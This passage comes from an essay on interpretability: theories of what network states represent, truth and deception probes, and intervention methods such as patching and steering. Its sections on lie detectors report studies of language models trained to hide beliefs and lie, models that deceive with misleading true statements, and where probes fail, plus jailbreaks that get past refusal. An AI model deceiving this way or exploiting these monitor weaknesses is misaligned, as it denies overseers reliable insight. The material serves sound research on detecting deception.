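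In Harding's example, BERT has been fine-tuned to judge grammar and wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose the word was nearly always a verb in the training sentences, and the earlier layers did what training had shaped them to do. Followers of Karen Neander, who emphasise the layers that produce the activation, would usually deny that this is misrepresentation, since nothing malfunctioned. Someone who looks at how the later layers use the activation can still call it misrepresentation.

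Nicholas Shea's account, which he calls varitel semantics, combines these ideas. One way for a component to represent a property, on this account, is to carry correlational information about the property that helps explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is something the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. In the agreement case, the layer's activations correlate with the number of the subject, the correlation helps explain why the network chooses the right verb, and training rewarded choosing the right verb. Shea therefore has a reason to say that the layer represents "number of the subject" rather than "number of letters in the sentence", which correlates with the activations just as reliably but doesn't help explain why the network chooses the right verb.

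Conceptual role semantics holds that a state's content depends on its role among the system's other states. That may be enough to explain how a state represents linguistic properties, but the theory's defenders have to add something to explain how it represents things outside the text, such as a causal link between the word "Paris" and the city.

### Does training history matter?

Teleosemantics and Shea's account both depend on a system's history, and the history of a language network is messy. BERT first learns to fill in missing words and may then be fine-tuned to judge grammar. GPT-3 can take on a new task from instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and Harding finds it unclear whether this should count as a process that stabilises a function. Companies also drop their less successful networks, so there is arguably selection among whole networks as well as learning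 within each one.

What a network's internal state is about could depend on which stage of training we consider. Pre-training rewards the network only for predicting text, which might suggest its internal states are about words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose view Harding discusses, think later tuning encourages networks to perform tasks that involve the world. If so, the same direction might be about the word "Paris" after pre-training and the city after tuning, even if the activations had barely changed.

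The XOR network was never trained, because Jurafsky and Martin chose its weights by hand. One could say that their intentions gave its units a function. But suppose a faulty program had written the same weights by accident. If function requires training or design, the second unit in the accidental network doesn't represent that both inputs are on, though it behaves exactly like the original unit in every experiment. Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, in which lightning creates an exact duplicate of a person, and some accept that the duplicate would have no thoughts at first. An interpretability researcher has less reason to accept the same conclusion about a network, since she wants to predict and explain how it behaves now.

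Harding avoids the problem by letting the researcher choose the task. On her account, a layer represents number relative to that task, whatever the network's history. This makes the tests feasible, but two researchers who choose different tasks could assign different contents to the same state without either being wrong.

### Several vehicles in one network

A theory of content doesn't identify the vehicles, which are the internal states that do the representing. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post, treats content and vehicles as separate research questions. For an image network, a question about content is whether it represents dogs or only fluffy things, while a question about vehicles is whether single units or other directions do the representing.

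Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we shouldn't expect each network to have only one kind of vehicle. The weights store something different from what an activation carries during a run. Within a run, directions are one kind of vehicle, and relations between activations are another. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, compares the activations at pairs of words to determine how much each draws on the other. This makes whatever is implicit in the relation between two activations available to the rest of the network. Older recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into a single activation, have no operation that makes this comparison.

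Mallory also distinguishes formats. Some representations are purely nominal, such as the number that a network's vocabulary assigns to a word: if "cat" is 900 and "dog" is 901, nothing follows about cats and dogs. Others are analogue, in that the vehicles are arranged like the things they stand for. Suppose, for example, that the activations for the twelve months lay in a circle. That would be an analogue format, but it would become what Mallory calls structural representation only if some operation used the distances between the points to work out the distances between the months. (Corey Maley rejects this distinction and holds that structural representation simply is analogue representation.)

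The usual probe reads the activation at one word at a time, so it could fail to detect which noun a verb depends on, even though an attention head can recover this by comparing two activations.

### What belief requires

Claims about truth and lying go beyond claims about grammatical number, because they attribute something like a belief to the network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that we therefore need to know which proposition the network represents and what attitude it has to that proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Attitude matters too, since a network that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. A direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" identifies, at best, a concept,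 not a proposition or an attitude to one.

Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which would explain networks in terms of attitudes to propositions. One challenge he sets for this approach is thought logging, which means recording all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. The system doesn't need to have a mind, because he uses a generalised notion of attitudes on which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70.

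He relates the project to a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, if we knew all the physical facts about him but nothing about his mind. Donald Davidson's version allowed only facts about behaviour. Interpretability researchers are closer to the situation Lewis described, since they can inspect every weight and activation.

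Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use this access to look for an internal representation of truth, a way in which the network tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to work out what to write. Economists can find out whether a person expects rain by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. This method doesn't work on a language network, because nobody can pay it and there is no reason to think it would care about the money. The paper proposes four standards for an internal representation of truth, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

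The first is accuracy. On questions where the network ought to know the answer, the representation should mostly be right, because we attribute beliefs to the network to explain its success. Davidson similarly held that anyone interpreting a stranger's language must start by assuming that the stranger is right about such things as whether it is raining.

The second standard, coherence, requires that the representation respect logic and paraphrase. If the network strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also give the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job candidates. Without uniformity, we could never read the network's beliefs on the questions we care about, whose answers we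 don't already know.

The fourth is use, which is harder to test for belief than for grammar. Changing a subject from singular to plural has one obvious effect on the verb. The effect of changing a belief depends on the network's goals, since an honest network and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for cases where the goal is clear. For example, someone who doesn't want to get wet asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If we push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the network recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation.

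Accuracy replaces Harding's information criterion, and coherence and uniformity are new. The possibility of misrepresentation needs no separate criterion, because anything that tags sentences as true can also tag false ones that way.

### Do truth probes find beliefs?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the same two philosophers (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had earlier tested two methods that were supposed to read a network's beliefs from its activations. They gave LLaMA 30b, a language model with 60 layers, true and false statements on several subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and recorded the activation near the end of each statement.

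The first method, from Azaria and Mitchell, is an ordinary nonlinear probe with the labels "true" and "false". For each subject, Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes on the other subjects, tested them on that subject, and kept the best. Accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals, where the statements overlapped heavily with the training set on cities. These results look like evidence of a general representation of truth.

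They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They tested probes trained on few negations, then trained new probes on all the original statements plus the negations from the other subject.

| Test statements | Layer 60 (%) | Layer 56 (%) | Layer 52 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
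| Negated facts, few negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies, few negations in training | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, with negated facts in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

Five of the six results without extra training are below chance. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would score roughly 18% on the negated facts, because it would misclassify the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. These five scores lie between that and chance, so the probes were somewhat sensitive to negation but nowhere near enough. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the un-negated version of every test statement.

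The second method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), doesn't need labels. Burns and colleagues train a probe on pairs of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. If $p$ is the probability of truth that the probe assigns, training minimises the average of

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe could satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy often above 80%. Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible, although their probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word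 "not". Levinstein and Herrmann had applied Burns and colleagues' procedure for hiding this clue, but it didn't work on their data.

A cleverer procedure might, but they think both methods have a deeper problem. To train a probe on labels, we need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and on such statements "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "asserted in textbooks". The statements that would separate these properties are often the ones nobody can confidently label. CCS avoids labels, but coherence alone leaves too many candidates. On any question where most people have an opinion, "most people believe it" will be true of exactly one of the statement and its negation. (Their algebraic version of the argument, which uses "true and commonly believed", doesn't quite work. If a statement is true but obscure, neither it nor its negation has that property, so the pair would add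 up to 0 and the formula would penalise the probe.)

Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be detecting a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle gives bad stock tips so consistently that she can make good predictions by reversing them. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't what he believes or what he acts on when he buys his own shares.

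Language networks may still have beliefs. Some critics argue that they can't, because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. This reply seems right, and it leaves experiments to settle whether language networks have beliefs.

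### Truth and deception probes in 2026

Later probes are much more accurate on data that resembles their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes for deceptive outputs on networks of four sizes. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive output above a random honest one, was at least 0.998, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average to between 0.979 and 0.983, even for styles the probes hadn't seen. The failure resembles the negation problem, except that here the extra training worked.

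The results for uniformity were worse. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes failed to transfer from one domain to another. Herrmann and Levinstein had already noted weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a more complicated decoding method than a single direction, as long as it worked across domains.

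What a probe detects also depends on what its training labels mean. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the dataset Liars' Bench counts a reply as a lie if the network was instructed to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition is reasonable, but it infers belief from behaviour. A probe trained on such data might respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to a conflict between what the network says and what it believes.

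One could judge from behaviour alone whether a network represents something. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) attributes beliefs to language models based only on their answers to questions, and finds that these answers can be consistent and logically coherent on the inputs it tests. But it acknowledges that question-answering gives a narrow view of belief. The method seems especially unpromising for detecting lies, since a good liar's answers are also consistent.

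In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 networks to hold a hidden belief that contradicts what they say, then checked that the belief appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. According to the paper's summary post, most existing networks of this kind don't pass both checks. The study also tested four lie detectors on 31 networks, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were simply prompted to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable networks. On the 13 trained networks, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. That figure overstates the judge's general accuracy, because the test used only networks whose hidden beliefs showed up in their reasoning. Cooney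 concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a network believes.

It may be unclear which belief to look for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language networks play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A network that says in character that the moon landings were faked might have one representation of what is true and another of what the character believes. A probe trained on ordinary statements can't help us tell these representations apart, because they agree on those statements.

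Finally, a network can deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source networks reliably deceive with misleading statements. For example, someone asked whether a report is finished might answer "I've been working on it all morning", which may be true even if she has barely started the report. If it is true, a perfect truth probe would correctly classify it as true and miss the deception.

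### Is there a fact about what a network represents?

The search for the true content may be a mistake. Frances Egan, whose view Wu describes, holds that attributions of mental content are interpretations that theorists supply, not descriptions of a state's intrinsic properties. The idea carries over easily to networks. We can account for every output of the XOR network with $h_1 - 2h_2$ without mentioning that one unit counts the ones, though that description helps a reader follow the arithmetic.

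The standards themselves give this view some support. Harding's contents depend on the task the researcher stipulates. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect that what satisfies it will change as measuring techniques improve. It would be odd if a network acquired beliefs because somebody invented a better probe. They could reply that better tools only reveal a pattern that was there already, but they also say that a representation too scattered for us to find would not usefully count as one. (A more drastic option, which Harding mentions without endorsing, is that talk of representation in networks is simply false.)

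Yetman defends the realist side. A system represents something if a state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism. The main reason to believe in such states is that they unify our explanations. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes, with different muscle movements each time, and a representation of where the feeder is explains all of them. Goldstein and Levinstein also defend the claim that language networks represent the world, against the charges that they merely predict words or rely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

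A deflationist can accept the squirrel example and say that the neural state causes the behavior, while "where the feeder is" is just our name for that state. This view is hard to refute, but the name isn't arbitrary. Calling a direction "plural" lets us predict which verbs will change when we alter it, and calling it "blue" wouldn't. Wu notes that even a deflationist has to explain why certain systems are suited to this kind of interpretation and others aren't. For grammatical number, the two sides would run the same experiments and expect the same results, so it matters little who is right. It matters more for lying, because if belief is only a useful description, there may be no answer to whether the network playing the conspiracy theorist lied, beyond which description better predicts its behavior.

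Both sides also have to decide how demanding the criteria should be. They can look too easy to meet, since the metal strip in an old thermostat seems to meet all three of Harding's. The strip bends with the temperature, the thermostat uses the bend to switch the heating, and a candle under the strip will make it give a wrong reading. Chalmers is happy with this result. William Ramsey, whom Yetman quotes, complains that calling every causally relevant state a representation makes the idea "utterly vacuous". Wu would set a much stricter requirement, that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer.

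The criteria can also be too strict if taken literally. Harding's test for use requires changing a layer's information about one property without changing its information about any other. In the XOR network, no change to the hidden layer could remove the information about whether both inputs are on while preserving the information that two inputs are on. Harding accepts that related properties can only be separated approximately, and that sometimes there may be no fact about which of them a layer represents.

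Yetman thinks Shea asks too much in a different way, by tying representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down and reliably gets lost still has a map. A network that reliably lies looks like the same case, because it has to represent the truth to avoid saying it. If we counted only true answers as success, we would have to say the network lacks the representation that a lie detector is meant to find. Shea could answer that the network's task is to deceive and that it succeeds, but then the content depends on describing the task correctly.

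## What do interventions on activations add?

Harding's second criterion for representation is that the network uses the information in a layer. A careful intervention can test this, but a probe can't.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The researcher runs the network up to a chosen layer, changes some of the activations there, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The three common methods differ in what she changes the activations to.

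Ablation removes something from a network's activations. A researcher can set a unit to zero or to its average over many inputs, or subtract the part of the activation that lies along some direction.

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from a different run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the network now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

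Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. The direction might be the difference between the average activation on requests the network refuses and the average on requests it answers.

In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) gives the hidden layer (2, 1) and the output 0, while (0, 1) gives (1, 0) and the output 1. Here is what several edits do to the run on (1, 1):

| Edit | Hidden layer | Output |
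|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Ablate $h_2$, setting it to zero | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Ablate $h_2$, setting it to its average | (2, 0.25) | 1.5 |
| Patch $h_1$ from the run on (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Patch both units from the run on (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Steer by adding 1 to $h_1$ | (3, 1) | 1 |

The two ablations of $h_2$ give different outputs, so "we ablated $h_2$" doesn't fully describe the experiment. In patching, whether a unit seems to matter can depend on which pair of inputs the researcher chose. Patching $h_1$ alone has no effect for one pair, but patching it from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0.

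### Why an edit is evidence of a cause

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this difference. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that comes from outside and can affect Y only through X. A probe's success, like the barometer's, shows a correlation, in this case between an activation and some property. Editing the activation is like pushing the needle, so it can test whether the activation affects the network's output.

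Networks suit this account unusually well because a researcher can set any activation exactly and rerun the same input. However, she is editing numerical values, so to conclude that grammatical number makes a difference to the verb, she must change the information about grammatical number and nothing else that affects the verb. Harding's two safeguards are meant to ensure this, which is the difficult part in practice.

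### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: what occurs together, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply this ladder to interpretability in *Position* (2026). Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a user bypasses the refusal with a specially designed prompt (a jailbreak).

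| Rung | Question | What the answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the network refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The network represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the network refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
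| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the refusal, what change to the activation would have made the network refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. For example, activations at layer 20 may predict refusal only because information in an earlier layer affects both by separate routes. Editing the layer 20 activations can test whether they affect refusal themselves.

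A patch that brings about refusal shows only that the edit was enough to produce it. Calling the patched component "the mechanism" also implies that the model would not refuse without that component and that nothing else could produce refusal. Ablation can mislead too, because removing the component that usually produces a behaviour may appear to have no effect if another component takes over. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on such backup components, which normally do little. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to test both ways, by putting the component's activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without the behaviour, and then doing the reverse.

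Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about particular edits. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same weights (and the same random seed, if the network samples its words) and change one activation, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify, such as whether the network would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Nobody knows exactly which activations would amount to recognising it, or what else should change with them. Joshi and colleagues' open questions include when patching a transformer answers this kind of counterfactual.

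### What moves the probe and what moves the network

Researchers often use a probe to decide where to intervene, assuming that the parts of an activation that most affect the probe's output also most affect the network's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decodability is Not Causality* on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language network with about 9 billion parameters. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

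Their probe was a single direction at layer 20, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's activations into 16,384 features, and ranked these by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's. They also ranked the features by gradient, meaning how fast the gap between the network's scores for "True" and "False" changes when a feature changes slightly. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

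They then ablated sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation, and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's own output changed, as a fraction of its original size.

| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers flipped (%) | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing most to the probe's output, given how active they are | 17.6 | 0.399 |
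| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4 | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Editing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's output over three times as far as editing those high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many of the network's answers. The network still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips don't come from an edit that broke it. Choosing important features by the probe's weights would therefore have given a poor set to intervene on.

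The paper's title suggests a wider gap than the results do. Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so that direction did affect behaviour. The most effective set of 16 features also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for each feature's activity as well as its direction. The gap also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Features high in both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

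In a run on 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so it did not make the network honest. Removing more features also did not always have a larger effect. As the researchers ablated more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the later ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

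Tiwari and colleagues studied one network, one layer and one autoencoder. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap in four networks and explain why we should expect one. Suppose a layer has two units that are always equal, and the output is $h_2$. A probe on $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but raising $h_1$ alone doesn't change the output. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because "the output is $h_1$" and "the output is $h_2$" fit equally well as long as the two units never differ. In general, we can learn from ordinary inputs how the output depends on the activation only along the directions in which activations ordinarily vary, and an edit may go in another direction.

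Guo and colleagues ablated single features in the four networks and tested two ways of predicting whether the output would go up or down. Where the ablation had an effect, predictions from the gradient were right in 91–97% of cases and predictions from a probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and many of the features were never active at the last word, the only word the probe used. The gradient describes only small changes, and its prediction was badly off for most features when Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's largest natural activation.

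### The right output by an unusual route

Even when an edit has exactly the predicted effect, it may not have worked by changing the information that the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input $x$, the hidden layer and the output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. It seems obvious that the network computes its output through $h_3$.

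Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 means changing the activation until its component along $v$ matches the one from the other run, and leaving everything at right angles to $v$ as it was:

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + \left(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\right)v$$

Suppose we patch along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The activations are $h' = (5, 0, 5)$ and $h = (1, 0, 1)$, so their components along $v$ are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the difference by $v$ gives $(2, 2, 0)$, and adding this to $h$ gives the patched activation $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for $x = 5$, although $h_3$ still has its value from the $x = 1$ run.

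Patching $h_1$ alone would give (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Patching $h_2$ alone would change nothing, because $h_2$ is zero in both runs. The combined direction works because the difference between the two runs comes from $h_1$, and the patch puts half of that difference into $h_2$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch activates a dormant pathway but appears to show where the network stores the input.

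Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", this network continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the network passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward block (MLP) in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to it. They nevertheless searched that block using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They did the same in the running total after layer 8, which does carry the signal. The figures show how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A figure above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

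| Location | Direction found by training | Same direction, minus the part that has no effect on the next step | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running total | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three patches have about the same effect. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the original preference. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A search for a direction that changes the output may therefore succeed where training has put nothing relevant.

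Several developers of distributed alignment search co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The paper rejects the word "illusion" and regards these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. Its main argument is that Makelov and colleagues' test would also reject $h_3$, the supposedly genuine direction. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output. For $h_3$, which is (0, 0, 1), this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

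This figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. With the usual scaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes. Scaling therefore removes the shortfall, whereas according to a footnote in the reply it would increase it. The conclusion about the tiny network still holds, because the test can't distinguish the two directions either way. The "illusory" direction gives 2.6 without scaling, which is better than $h_3$, and both directions give 5 with scaling.

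We can also describe the network using the activation along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$. On ordinary inputs, the first component adds $x$ to the output, the second subtracts $x$, and $h_3$ adds $x$, so the output is $x - x + x$. Patching the first gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. On this description, (1, 1, 0) already carried the input, and the patch only stopped the second component from cancelling it. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in this example, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts of a real network contains such a pair of cancelling directions.

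Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a discovery of any kind, because patching the MLP block changed only 4.2% of the answers, compared with roughly 85% in their own study of a different network. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several components share the signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference when patched matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

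The two sides agree about what each edit does but disagree about how to describe the unedited network. More patches of the same kind may not settle that disagreement, which is a problem of identifiability. For GPT-2, though, the −8% supports the more cautious reading. Whether we describe the direction in the MLP block as dormant or as cancelled by something else, the information about name order doesn't normally reach the output through that block.

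### Activations the network never produces

No input makes the copying network produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), or the XOR network produce the ablated activation (2, 0). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such activations are very common in intervention experiments. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. With enough patches like this, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured the effects of three common techniques on language networks: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a form of distributed alignment search.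 In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

An unnatural activation can be harmless, for example if the next layer's weights cancel whatever is unnatural about it. The dangerous cases are those in which it sets off a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues build an example in which three units read an activation $(a, b, c, d)$:

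$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d)$$

The network answers "A" if the total is above zero and "B" otherwise. The natural A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0.25 through $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives 0.5 through $u_2$. The natural B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give zero. The unit $u_3$ is inactive in all four cases.

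To steer from B to A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, entirely through $u_3$. The second becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and scores 0.25 through $u_1$, one of the normal routes. Steering succeeds both times, and we can't tell from the answers that it worked in different ways.

Grant and colleagues propose moving an edited activation to the nearest point that lies between natural ones. When they do this to the first steered activation, the answer goes back to B, which they take to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural activation. The check is not entirely clean, because an activation can lie between natural ones without being natural. Here the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, yet it scores zero, so the network would answer B.

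An edit may also appear safe only because nobody tested it in a context that would reveal the problem. In an extension of the same example, the steered activation makes the network answer "A" in some contexts, but in others it makes the network give a third answer, "C", which it would not normally give there.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train distributed alignment search to favour edits that land near the average natural activation with the intended properties. On an artificial task, this reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits produced the intended answer over 99% of the time with or without the change. On a kind of input not used to train the search, edits that stayed closer to natural activations also tended to work better. But they note that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely without ruling them out.

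### What a well-controlled intervention supports

These experiments suggest some controls. A researcher can compare her edit with random edits of the same size, check that the output still makes sense, patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction, report how far the edited activation is from natural ones, and test on inputs that she didn't use to choose the edit. If the effect survives these controls, she can claim that this edit, on these inputs, changes this outcome by a certain amount. In Tiwari and colleagues' case, the claim is that ablating 16 particular features at layer 20 flips about 12% of Gemma's true-or-false answers when it is instructed to deceive. The effect also varies across statements. When they broke a similar result down by type of statement, ten of the twelve types had some flips and two had none.

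Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They based this judgment on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use only out of habit, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

How much the difference matters depends on what the finding is for. A company that wants its network to refuse more often needs only what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, a direction that reliably changes refusal on the kinds of prompts its users send. It doesn't have to know whether the network uses that direction when nobody is steering. A company that wants to monitor that direction for signs that a jailbreak is working needs to know this, because nobody is editing the activations during a real jailbreak.

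## How can we tell which concept a layer represents?

Even a well-controlled intervention leaves open how to label what the researcher changed. Bau and colleagues studied an image network trained only to name scenes, such as airfields and hangars, and found units that responded to aeroplanes. Such a unit could plausibly help, because hangars often contain aeroplanes. If switching it off made the network worse at recognising hangars, we would know that the unit carries some information that the network uses. But the unit might respond to any long metal object, and we might never notice if we tested it only on photographs of hangars.

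Theories of content try to say what would make "aeroplane" the right name. Researchers also need a way to find the name from evidence.

### Three ways to name a unit

Bau and colleagues' method, network dissection, starts from photographs in which every region already has a label, such as "wheel" or "grass". For each unit, it finds the regions where the unit is most active and measures how well they overlap with the labelled ones:

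$$\text{overlap score} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

If the active region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels and have 50 in common, the score is 50/150, or 33%. The unit gets the label with the highest score.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2023) objects that the right label may not be on the list. If the list contains "aeroplane" and "bus" but not "shiny tube", network dissection will never return "shiny tube". Bas van Fraassen made the same point more generally about scientists who infer that the best available explanation is true. They can only choose among the explanations somebody has thought of, so they may end up with the best of a bad lot.

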